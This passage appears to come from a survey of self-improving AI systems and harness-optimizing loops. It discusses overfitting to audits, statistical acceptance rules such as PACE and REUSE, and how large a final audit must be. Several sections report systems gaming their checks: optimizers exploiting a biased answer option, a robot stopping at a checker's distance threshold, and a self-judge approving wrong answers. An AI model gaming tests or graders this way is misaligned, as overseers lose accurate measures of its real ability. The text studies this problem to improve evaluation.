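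The rules may also have been too specific to the development questions. They addressed ambiguities that had caused failures on those questions, such as the difference between gross and net interest, and the held-out questions were about other companies. With nine questions, Galeone and colleagues could not rule out either a useful gain or a loss.

The same optimizer succeeded when asked to reduce costs. It cut them to 33% of the original on the development questions and 34% on the held-out ones, mainly by using a cheaper model to extract information from filings. The change in accuracy was within noise. The cost reduction of about two thirds was much larger than the differences between identical runs, which had reached 17%.

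### Shortcuts in evolved agents

Some optimizers rewrite an agent's entire harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and program code around a model whose weights stay fixed. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied why such changes raise audit scores. They tested three optimizers and eleven models on mathematics, coding, a test of creative association and a simulated household, in 25 combinations. Each audit had 35 to 120 tasks.

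They compared the original and final harnesses with two altered versions. One was the original harness with as much computation as the final one used. The other was the final harness with any shortcuts disabled. This divides the audit gain into three parts:

overfitting = final harness − final harness without shortcuts

extra computation = original harness with more computation − original harness

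remainder = final harness without shortcuts − original harness with more computation

For example, one optimizer's new harness solved 13 more of 48 software-repair tasks than the original. Three of the 13 depended on a rule that discouraged long fixes because successful fixes to the audit tasks had usually been short. Giving the original harness the same number of model calls accounted for another three. The remaining seven came from changes that looked generally useful, such as telling the model when an attempted edit had failed.

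In the 21 combinations with a significant audit gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Ding and colleagues treat the remaining third as an upper limit on the general improvement, because the AI agent that searched for shortcuts and the human who checked its findings may have missed some. The percentages vary greatly between tasks. On three of the software-repair combinations, the researchers found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computation.

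The mathematics benchmark shows how a bias in the audit can go undetected in a held-out test. In 21 of its 35 audit questions, one multiple-choice option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and this option was always the right answer. All three optimizers found the pattern and told the agent to favor this option, or wrote code that selected it. The held-out questions had the same flaw. One small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had this option, but only 22 of the other 71.

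In the household simulator, the optimizer's program for the smallest model was 503 lines long and never called the model. It used a table of likely places for each object and fixed sequences of steps for tasks such as heating and cleaning. The program completed every audit task and 93% of new ones, including types of task that weren't in the audit. Ding and colleagues count the gain as overfitting because the program relies on the simulator's fixed rules. The gain is false only if the score is meant to represent ability in unfamiliar surroundings, since the program would be a good solution for a developer who only needed to control that simulator.

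Outside the household tasks, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the audit gain in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as large in eight. In four, the new harness did worse than the original on the held-out tasks. Two of these four were software-repair harnesses in which Ding and colleagues had found no shortcuts, and their audit gains were just four and six tasks out of 48. Noise could plausibly explain those gains, because the optimizer had picked the highest-scoring of several harnesses and the significance test compared only that one with the original.

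Choosing the final harness on a separate validation set improved performance on the held-out tasks in 10 of 16 combinations and reduced it in the other 6. It raised the average by about 8 points on both the household and software-repair tasks, but by less than 1 point in mathematics. A validation set can expose a harness that fits only the original audit, but not one that exploits a flaw both sets share.

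A harness can also score higher because it uses more computation. In the creativity test, which asks for many varied answers, one new harness called the model 20 times per question. Its higher score is real, but a developer could have achieved much of it with extra computation and no selection. According to Ding and colleagues' summary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) similarly found that evolved harnesses did not reliably beat repeated sampling or step-by-step refinement with the same computing budget.

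### Results from other self-improving systems

Among 114 published studies of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues found 24 in which the developers' own experiments showed a gain that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. In 11 of these, the score used for selection and the outside test gave conflicting results for the same systems. In five, the gain was smaller on the outside test or didn't carry over to another kind of task. In seven, the gain reversed in later rounds or failed to recur in new runs. In the last, the outside test itself was compromised.

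The 24 cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because most studies did not report the two kinds of score in a way that would reveal a disagreement between them. Also, six of the cases concerned a comparison method or a rejected version rather than the system the study proposed.

Noise is easiest to identify when researchers rerun a winning candidate unchanged. In a system called Athanor, the winner's first score was higher than the average of its later scores in 19 of 23 cases. If luck had played no part in the selection, about half should have been higher. In another system, MedForge-RSI, the best result from a single run often didn't recur with other random seeds.

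Other cases look more like audit bias. In a robotics loop, a checker counted an object as reached once the robot was within a certain distance, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. Its new skills repeatedly passed their tests, including trials in new scenes, but it never completed the intended task in 123 rounds. Those skills would have kept passing in more trials with the same checker.

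Self-training can have the same problem when the model grades its own answers. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge approved 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that matched hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. Hu and Tang also report that *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-training, found that measured improvements can be artifacts of the evaluation.

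Some gains shrink because the outside test covers different tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself, improved from 51% to 93% on the 60 tasks that guided its changes. It gained 10 and 13 points on two other coding benchmarks, which shows that part of what it learned was useful elsewhere. A system evolved by another method lost 3 points on one of those benchmarks. Because the tasks differ, the gap between the agent's 42-point gain and its smaller gains doesn't measure how much the first was inflated.

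Gains on fresh tests can also shrink over successive rounds. ECG-RSI, which revises how it produces its own training data, cut its error rate on the feedback set from 40% to 21% in three rounds. Over the same rounds, its gains on seven outside benchmarks fell from 13 points to 3 and then to 0.4, and scores on three of them dropped in the last round. This could be because it overfit to the feedback set or because there were few general improvements left to make.

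When a developer publishes only the best of many submissions to a public leaderboard, the optimizer's curse inflates the published score. Reuse can add to the error if earlier scores shaped later versions. A-Evolve-Training, a system that used a public leaderboard inside its loop, reached record development scores without improving on its outside target. The two scores alone don't show how much of the difference came from noise, reuse or a mismatch between the tests.

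## Whether stricter acceptance rules yield better systems

Greedy acceptance keeps any change that raises the audit score, but a higher score on a small audit is weak evidence of improvement. Researchers have recently added statistical tests to self-improvement loops so that a change needs stronger evidence to be accepted. These tests reduce false promotions, but they may not lead to a better final system because they also reject some real improvements.

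### False promotions and missed gains

Suppose a loop tests one candidate per round on new audit items, and each candidate is either 3 points better than the incumbent or 1 point worse. A conventional test at the 5% level requires a gain of 1.64 standard errors. A very strict test, which would accept a useless change only about 3 times in 100,000, requires 4 standard errors. The average true gain per round, in points, is then:

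| Candidates that help | Audit noise | Greedy acceptance | 5% test | Very strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 4 points | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

If the noise variance is 0.1 per item, an audit of about 60 items has noise of 4 points, and one of 4,000 items has noise of 0.5 points. With the larger audit, all three rules do about equally well. With the smaller one, greedy acceptance is the best rule if half of the candidates help and the worst if only a tenth do. The very strict test accepts almost nothing on the smaller audit, so the system's quality barely changes.

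### PACE, a betting test for each change

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule that works like a series of bets. The rule compares the candidate with the incumbent one audit item at a time and skips items that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, on each remaining item, multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the candidate is right or by 0.5 if the incumbent is. It accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first.

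A candidate that never loses needs eight wins, because seven bring the wealth to only 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6. A candidate that loses once needs ten wins, and one that loses five times needs sixteen.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent to 5%. For such a candidate, each item on which the two differ is at best a fair coin toss, so the bet doesn't raise the wealth on average, since (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. Even if the loop stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the average final wealth can't exceed the starting value of 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because the limit holds whenever the loop stops. A clearly better candidate needs only a few items, which saves evaluations.

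The size of the bet limits which improvements the test can detect. It takes about 1.7 wins to make up for one loss, so the wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the items on which the two differ. A candidate that is truly 2 points better and differs on 10% of items wins only 60% of them. Its wealth tends to shrink, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is slightly below one half, even with unlimited items. With smaller bets that multiply the wealth by 1.2 or 0.8, the same candidate would typically pass after about 1,500 items, but a candidate that never lost would need 17 wins to pass instead of eight.

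### What the PACE guarantee leaves uncovered

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 200 useless candidates could accept up to ten on average without exceeding it.

The proof also assumes that the loop's earlier decisions have not fitted the candidate to the audit items. ZayxShawn's loop uses the same items in every round, so this assumption fails after the first round. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits and leaves the effect of reuse to experiments. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds if a loop picks the highest scorer among several candidates and then tests it on the same items, because the luck that helped it win also raises its test score.

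The test does not protect against audit bias either. The guarantee covers only false promotions, so a rule that rejected every change would also satisfy it.

### Experiments with a planted improvement

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Another language model edited their prompts once per round. The audit had 40 items, and 120 separate items were used afterward to check whether each accepted change had helped. A change counted as false if accuracy on those 120 items did not rise, so edits with no effect counted as false too.

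In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, which the proposer could remove for a large gain on GSM8K. These are averages over five runs:

| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Gain on separate items, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy acceptance | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3B | Greedy acceptance | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
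| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

In every run, PACE accepted the planted improvement and nothing else, with about 18% fewer evaluations. For the 1.5B model, this made no difference to the final system. For the 3B model, greedy acceptance sometimes kept a very harmful edit. Its results had a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE, so ZayxShawn does not treat the 20-point difference in averages as established. A paired test on a fixed number of items did as well as PACE on both models.

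This experiment is easy for a strict rule because the one real improvement is very large. To reach a wealth of 20, a candidate must be at least eight items ahead at some point, which is 20 points on a 40-item audit. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained all 18, although 17% of the changes greedy acceptance let through were harmful. PACE would almost never have accepted a real improvement of 3 points.

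In the second experiment, no large improvement was available. The models sampled their answers at random, so audit scores varied from run to run. Greedy acceptance kept between 13 and 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE kept fewer than one per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points (standard deviation 3.0 over three runs) and the 1.5B model lost 3.1 (standard deviation 7.0). The 3B model lost nothing, even though all 13 or so changes it accepted per run counted as false. Results were similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on science questions. A high rate of false promotion can therefore leave performance unchanged when most of the changes have no effect.

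### REUSE, one error budget for a whole run

A loop can control the errors of a whole run by dividing one error budget among all its tests. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each test an equal share. If a loop will make at most 1,600 comparisons and should have at most a 5% chance of any false promotion, each test gets a level of 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. The Statistical Gödel Machine, a 2025 design by Wu, Yin and colleagues, divides its budget this way, according to Sun and colleagues. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

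The Bonferroni correction doesn't cover adaptive reuse, because each of the 1,600 tests is still valid only if its candidate was chosen independently of the audit. REUSE, a method proposed by Sun and colleagues, does cover it. The proposer receives only the loop's decision on whether to accept a candidate and, if it accepted one, which one. It receives no audit scores or items, though it may use any other data. As with the Ladder, limiting the number of possible messages limits the number of candidates that the audit could have led to. REUSE reserves part of the error budget for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred.

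Suppose the loop is in round t, has accepted p changes so far and tests K candidates per round. The earlier acceptances could have happened in C(t−1, p) combinations of rounds, where C is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t−1. Each could have been any of K candidates, which gives C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories. With a total error level α, each comparison gets

δ = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹ ]

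The extra factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The first two factors divide the budget among rounds and among numbers of acceptances. The shares 1/[t(t+1)] add up to 1 over all future rounds, so the number of rounds doesn't have to be known in advance.

For round 10, with two earlier acceptances, eight candidates and a 5% error level, there are C(9, 2) = 36 ways to place the acceptances and 8² = 64 ways to choose the accepted candidates. This makes 2,304 histories, and

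δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512) = 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion. REUSE spends half of this on the decision to accept and half on a lower limit for the size of the gain. If the two systems differ on a share d of n audit items, the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect is approximately

√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

With d = 5% and ln(2/δ) = 20.7, the smallest reliably detectable gain is √(2 × 0.05 × 20.7/2,000), or 3.2 points, on a 2,000-item audit and 1.4 points on a 10,000-item audit. On the 2,000-item audit, the systems would differ on about 100 items, and the candidate would have to win 80 of them, compared with 59 under an ordinary 5% test.

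Because the formula depends on δ only through a logarithm, protecting against billions of possible errors raises the required gain by a factor of about four. Even so, REUSE is unusable on the small audits of many agent loops. In the first round of the example, a candidate would need 11 wins without a loss. In round 10, it would need 30, which is impossible on an audit of 16 items.

Sun and colleagues also prove that some growth in the threshold is unavoidable for a broad class of rules that accept a candidate when its standardized gain is large enough. In their proof, a hostile proposer adds a useless random component to each real improvement and sizes the improvement so that the loop accepts the candidate only if the useless component happens to raise its audit score. After enough acceptances, the proposer combines the accepted useless components into one candidate, which has no true gain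 but scores well on the audit, like the majority vote of coin tossers. Under these rules, a guarantee against every proposer therefore requires a growing threshold, but an honest proposer is unlikely to follow such a strategy.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest cover type from terrain features. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model proposed up to eight changes per round, such as a new learning rate or a different set of features, to a conventional machine learning program. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one audit of 2,000 or 10,000 items. They used another 50,000 examples to measure the true effect of each accepted change, and counted the promotion as false if that effect was zero or negative.

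The table gives the average true gain in points over 30 runs, the number of changes accepted per run and the total number of false promotions:

| Rule | True gain, 2,000 items | Accepted per run | False in 30 runs | True gain, 10,000 items | Accepted per run | False in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, if positive | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
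| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE prevented every false promotion, but the final systems were no better than those from greedy acceptance. With 2,000 items, best-of-8 selection ended 0.02 points ahead of REUSE, with a standard error of 0.25. Best-of-8 selection made 75 false promotions, but they did little damage because the worst lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points and the loop had 200 rounds to find further improvements.

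The Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 items it missed about two thirds of the available gain. At that audit size, it requires a measured gain of about 2 points for a candidate that differs from the incumbent on 5% of items, while the changes that greedy acceptance kept were worth 0.5 points on average. With 10,000 items, the required gain falls to about 0.9 points and the Bonferroni rule nearly catches up.

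### How REUSE avoided missing gains

The REUSE formula doesn't explain why REUSE did so much better than the Bonferroni rule. Even when the loop tests only one candidate at a time, its fourth test after three acceptances requires a p-value below 0.00006, nearly as strict as the Bonferroni level of 0.00003.

The more likely explanation is that the loops searched differently. The other rules in the table tested up to eight candidates on the audit in every round. With REUSE, the proposer kept revising a draft based on the draft's accuracy on 20,000 separate development examples, and submitted it to the audit only when it was clearly ahead on those examples. In ten further runs with 2,000 audit items, the proposer submitted about four drafts per run, and the loop accepted about three of them.

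Combining several small improvements into one submission makes them easier to detect. Suppose a change improves accuracy by 0.6 points and alters the result on 2% of items. On a 2,000-item audit, the gain is 1.9 standard errors, so the change has about a 2% chance of passing a test that requires 4 standard errors. Four such changes that affect different items improve accuracy by 2.4 points, while the standard error only doubles. Their combined gain is 3.8 standard errors, and the chance of passing rises to about 40%. However, a combination that improves accuracy overall may include a harmful change, which the test would not reveal.

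Another version of REUSE supports this explanation. It had no draft, and in each round it used the audit to test the candidate with the best development score. It made no false promotions either, but with 2,000 items it accepted only 1.0 change per run, even fewer than the Bonferroni rule did.

The draft also made the results more variable. With 2,000 items, REUSE gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points in four of its 30 runs, while no other method gained more than 7.5 in any run. Without those four runs, REUSE's average would be 6.5 points. The median gain was 6.9 points with REUSE and 7.2 with best-of-8 selection. The equal averages therefore reflect differences in the search as well as in the acceptance rule.

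Sun and colleagues isolated the audit test in a separate experiment with 10,000 audit items. They reduced the development set to 500 examples and let the proposer submit any draft that improved the score on it, so that more bad drafts would reach the audit. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine drafts that did not improve true performance and accepted 47, all of which did. An otherwise identical loop that accepted every submitted draft promoted six that did not improve true performance, the worst of which lowered it by 0.56 points. The two loops' final systems did not differ significantly in accuracy.

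REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain by adding up the lower limits for the accepted changes. In the ten further runs with 2,000 items, the certified gain averaged 0.7 points, while the true gain was 6.4. The certificate is valid but understates the improvement because each accepted change has its own margin of error. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final system directly with the starting one, which needs only one margin.

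### Stricter rules on small audits

Hu and Tang tested stricter rules under much harder conditions, with 16 or 64 audit items and twenty rounds. They compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives:

- The McNemar test accepts the best-scoring candidate if its wins and losses against the incumbent pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the best candidate on half of the audit and accepts it if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
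- The Bayes gate applies the Bayes rule described earlier, taking the average and spread of true gains from pilot runs.

They ran each rule with eight random seeds in the same four settings as in the previous section. These are the totals over all 32 runs for each rule and audit size, with the average true gain in points:

| Rule | Accepted, 16 items | Harmful | True gain | Accepted, 64 items | Harmful | True gain |
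|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 69 | 19 | 7.2 | 111 | 34 | 9.3 |
| Bayes gate | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 82 | 25 | 8.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 | 60 | 16 | 8.6 |
| McNemar test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 28 | 5 | 7.7 |

A change counts as harmful here if it lowered accuracy on 600 fresh items. That measurement has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, so some changes are misclassified.

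With 16 items, the rule that accepted the fewest harmful changes produced the worst systems. The McNemar test accepted three changes in 32 runs, none of them harmful, and missed most of the improvement that greedy acceptance achieved on TREC. To accept a change, the test needs at least five wins even with no losses, a measured gain of 31 points on 16 items. PACE would need a lead of eight items, or 50 points.

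The other two rules also did worse on average than greedy acceptance with 16 items. The Bayes gate was 2.1 points worse (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm was 1.6 points worse (standard error 1.2). Neither average difference is statistically significant, but the results make a substantial benefit unlikely. In individual settings, select-then-confirm was significantly worse on TREC with the larger model, where it lost in all eight paired runs. The Bayes gate was significantly worse on GSM8K, where its assumptions about the candidates came from a single pilot run.

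Some evidence favors stricter rules on tasks where greedy acceptance found little to improve. On GSM8K with 64 items, 15 of the 27 changes that greedy acceptance kept were harmful, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points with the McNemar test, though both figures are uncertain by 1 to 2 points.

Before these runs, Hu and Tang had also tried a PACE-like betting test that adjusted the size of each bet to the results so far. With 16 items, it accepted no changes on TREC or Banking77. With 64 items and the smaller model, it accepted one change in each of three TREC runs and gained 16.0 points, while greedy acceptance gained 17.8. The betting test's final audit score was 0.3 points too high, compared with 7.4 for greedy acceptance.

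### Better decisions without better runs

Stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang examined decisions one at a time. They took candidates from earlier runs, let each rule decide on newly drawn audit items, and measured the effect on other fresh items. These are the average true gains per decision, in points:

| Rule | 16 items | 64 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
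| PACE | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| McNemar test | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Select-then-confirm | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Bayes gate | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Always choosing correctly | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.61 |

With 16 audit items, every stricter rule beat greedy acceptance, and the Bayes gate gained the most. The gate avoided losses mainly by accepting fewer changes, in 8% of decisions compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. It was no better at recognizing good changes, since 59% of those it accepted were harmful, compared with 58% for greedy acceptance. Most of the gate's advantage disappeared with 128 items. The gate also depended on a relevant pilot. When its assumptions came from another task, it still avoided the losses of greedy acceptance but did no better than the McNemar test.

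The advantage on single decisions did not carry over to complete runs, partly because reusing an audit already makes greedy acceptance stricter. A loop that accepted 44% of changes would accept about nine in twenty rounds. In the complete runs with 16 items, greedy acceptance kept only about two, probably because lock-in blocked many of the harmful changes that a stricter rule would have caught.

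The value of the candidates also changes during a run. On TREC, most first rewrites helped and most later ones did harm. Single decisions came mostly from later rounds, where rejecting nearly everything is a good policy. In a complete run, however, rejecting the first good rewrite leaves the loop with a poor instruction for at least another round. The Bayes gate used separate assumptions for first and later rewrites to account for this difference, but it did not beat greedy acceptance.

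### Why the results differ

Audit size explains much of the difference between the Covertype results and those of Hu and Tang. With 2,000 items on Covertype, the noise was 0.5 points for a candidate that changed 5% of the results. Hu and Tang's instructions changed more answers and were tested on 16 items, so the noise was between 4 and 11 points. A strict test can find ordinary improvements in the first case but only huge ones in the second. PACE succeeded with 40 items because the planted improvement was huge. With 10,000 items on Covertype, best-of-8 selection and the three stricter rules all finished within 0.4 points of one another, as the calculation at the start of this section suggests.

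Restricting feedback probably mattered less. The proposer saw every audit score in the greedy loops on Covertype, but with 2,000 items, best-of-8 selection overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points, and REUSE by 0.05. The 5% test for each candidate, which ignores reuse, made four false promotions with 2,000 items. Its nominal error rate would have allowed 2,400 over the 30 runs if it had made the maximum of 48,000 comparisons. Clearly worse candidates almost never pass, and an incumbent with a score inflated by luck is hard to beat. REUSE's allowance for every possible history therefore removed only a small remaining risk in this experiment, though it could matter more with a proposer that exploits its feedback.

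REUSE could withhold audit scores because its proposer had 20,000 development examples to learn from. A developer with only a few hundred labeled tasks would have to divide them between the proposer and the audit. In Hu and Tang's study, the proposer received the same kind of feedback under every rule, so differences in feedback can't explain why the stricter rules failed to help.

Preventing false promotions also helps more when they do more harm. The benefit was small on Covertype, where each proposal could change at most two settings. It was larger in the PACE experiments, where a single bad edit could badly damage a prompt. In the second of those experiments, there were also no substantial gains for a strict rule to miss. The number of rounds matters too, because a loop with 200 rounds has many more chances than a loop with twenty to find a missed improvement again or replace a harmful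 change.

ZayxShawn recommends against PACE when real gains are likely to be small and missing one would be worse than accepting a bad change. For some developers, accepting a bad change is worse, for example if someone must review every change before release or if a harmful change is hard to reverse. They would be better off with three reliable changes than with thirteen that lead to the same accuracy.

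If the only aim is a better system, adding audit items is a safer choice than applying a stricter rule to a small audit. On TREC, increasing the audit from 16 to 64 items raised the true gain of greedy acceptance by 4.8 points for the smaller model and 5.8 for the larger one. No stricter rule beat greedy acceptance on TREC by more than 2.1 points at either audit size.

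## What a separate final audit can establish

Whichever acceptance rule a loop uses, the progress in its log is measured on the same items it used to decide which changes to keep. A final audit tests the finished system on items that played no part in proposing or selecting any candidate. This corrects the reported gain on average, but it cannot recover a better candidate that the loop rejected. A small final audit is also noisy, and even a large one can mislead if its grader shares the biases of the grader used for selection.

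### What 64 fresh items can correct

A fresh audit is free of selection bias because the final system is fixed before it is scored on the new items. The sampling error in its score averages zero, no matter how many candidates the loop tried or how often it reused its own audit.

Hu and Tang compared several ways of estimating a loop's gain over its starting instruction after 19 rounds. They used a separate set of 300 items as the reference. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which combines average bias with scatter, in points:

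| Estimate of the gain | Loops with 16 audit items | Loops with 64 | Loops with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own audit | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The loop's own audit, after shrinkage | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 16 fresh items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 fresh items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In the loops with 16 audit items, the loop's own estimate of the gain was 10.8 points too high on average. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed this bias and cut the error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 graded answers, a tenth of the number allotted for scoring candidates in the loop. But the remaining error was still about as large as the average true gain, which was 6.2 points.

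Shrinkage removed most of the average bias without any fresh items, but it was less accurate in individual settings, where its average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points under greedy acceptance. It corrected too much on TREC, where the first accepted changes were large real gains, and too little on the other tasks.

A fresh audit isn't always more accurate than the loop's own estimate. In the loops with 256 audit items, the loop's estimate was only 1.8 points too high on average, and its total error was smaller than that of a fresh audit with 64 or 128 items. By the formula for sampling noise, a fresh audit would have needed about 165 items to match it. However, a developer doesn't normally know how large the loop's bias is, and a fresh audit doesn't require them to guess.

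### How many items a final audit needs

As before, the noise in a paired comparison on n items is √(v/n), where v is the per-item variance. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level to detect a true gain Δ 80% of the time, the gain must be about 2.8 times the noise. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × v / Δ²

With v set to the share of items on which the two systems differ, the formula gives these approximate numbers of items:

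| True gain | Systems differ on 5% of items | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |

Reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes about 590 to 3,900 items across the range of per-item variances that Hu and Tang measured, 0.03 to 0.2. The errors of their fresh audits correspond to a variance of about 0.17. At that variance, a 64-item audit has a standard error of 5.2 points and can reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more.

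Verifying a whole run takes fewer items than verifying a single step. Suppose a loop accepts four changes, each worth 2 points and each altering the results on a different 10% of items. The total gain is four times one step's, and the variance is about four times as large, so the run needs about 480 items, roughly a quarter of the number needed for one step.

A small final audit is better at exposing a large overstatement than at confirming a small gain. With 200 items and a variance of 0.1, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 points. If a loop reports a gain of 15 points and this audit measures a gain of 2, most of the reported gain is false, but the developer can't tell whether the system improved. The finance agent's nine held-out questions similarly ruled out the reported 14-point gain but not a loss.

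### Choosing again after the final audit

These calculations assume that the developer chose the final system before seeing the fresh results. Suppose the developer instead tests the final systems from five runs on the same 64 items and releases the best. If the systems are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's measured gain will be too high by 1.16 × 5.2, or about 6 points, on average. The final audit becomes another selecting audit when the developer uses it to choose among runs in this way, or to pick the best version saved during one run. Chen and colleagues connect this to their null loop, since each reuse of the final benchmark adds another draw to the set from which the developer takes the maximum.

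Repeating the whole process until a system passes the final audit also weakens the result, as with the alignment tests. If ten systems with no real gain are each tested at the 5% level, and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. If the standard error is 5.2 points, systems with no real gain that pass a one-sided 5% test will show an average measured gain of 10.7 points.

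If a failed audit leads to another round of changes, the next system needs new items for its final audit. If the developer knows in advance that there will be five finalists, another option is to test each at the 1% level. This limits the risk of approving a useless one, but it requires about 50% more items and doesn't correct the winner's estimated gain.

### SIREN and choosing from a shortlist

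A developer may have only one pool of fresh items with which to choose among several finalists and estimate the result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method for this called SIREN. It starts after the search has ended:

1. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts or programs and collects items that the search never used.
2. SIREN splits the items at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
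3. It gives each finalist a weight proportional to exp(score/τ), using scores from the scoring half. A smaller τ puts more weight on the leader.
4. It averages the finalists' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
5. It repeats the split ten times and averages the results.

Within each split, SIREN uses each item either to set the weights or to measure performance, so luck that raises a finalist's weight doesn't also raise its measured score. To get a margin of error, SIREN calculates how much each item affects the estimate, both directly and through the weights. It then randomly varies the items' importance 2,000 times, which takes much less computation than rerunning the search.

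The weights change smoothly because a strict choice of the top scorer can flip when two finalists nearly tie. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, strict selection near ties produced intervals that contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, when they were meant to do so 95% of the time. With smooth weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

The guarantee assumes a large pool of independent items drawn from the tasks that matter, and a shortlist that doesn't depend on those items. It covers only the use of this shortlist. A new search with the same budget might produce a different one, and SIREN doesn't measure that variation.

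The quantity SIREN estimates also depends heavily on τ. In the main experiments, τ is 1 and accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, so two finalists with accuracies of 40% and 30% receive weights of 0.525 and 0.475. The estimate therefore describes a developer who picks from the shortlist almost at random, with a slight preference for better scores. A developer who plans to release the top scorer needs a different estimate.

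Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using two search methods and four budgets. They then checked whether each reporting method could tell if tuning had beaten the default prompt. The top finalist's score on the full pool gave the right answer in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN did so in 167. But SIREN's own weighted choice defined the right answer. In one case, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 19.3% with the weighted choice, so the reference counted tuning as a failure. Picking the top finalist on half of the items and testing it on the other half gave an average of 21.1%, which suggests that a developer who released the top finalist would have improved on the default.

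Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons mix estimation errors with differences between selection rules, but their figures allow a rough separation. The top finalist's score on the full pool exceeded SIREN's reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. It exceeded the average from repeated strict selection with held-out testing by only 0.7 to 0.9 points. The second gap is closer to the inflation caused by choosing and testing on the same items, and it is small compared with the inflation in Hu and Tang's 16-item loops.

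### Auditing winners instead of pairs

One final audit can't show whether a grader's winners are generally good, which a developer who will use the same grader for many selections may want to know. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies this problem in engineering design. A model predicts how well each candidate will do, a search picks the candidate with the highest prediction, and a more resource-intensive experiment measures its true value. In a selection loop, the audit corresponds to the model.

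A developer can check the grader by drawing random pairs of candidates and seeing whether it ranks them correctly. But a pool of N candidates contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 when N is 100, and misranking a single pair can lead to a bad choice. To guarantee that at most 1% of pools of 100 lead to a bad choice, the developer would have to show that the grader badly misranks fewer than about 1 in 500,000 pairs.

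The alternative is to let the grader pick a winner from one pool and compare it with a fresh candidate from outside the pool. Ma and Zhao prove that the tolerable error rate then shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the pool size, compared with 1/N² for random pairs. For a pool of 100 and a 1% failure rate, the tolerable error rate with winners is about 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the grader's error rate is below the tolerable level takes about 30,000 error-free comparisons with winners, or 1.5 million with random pairs.

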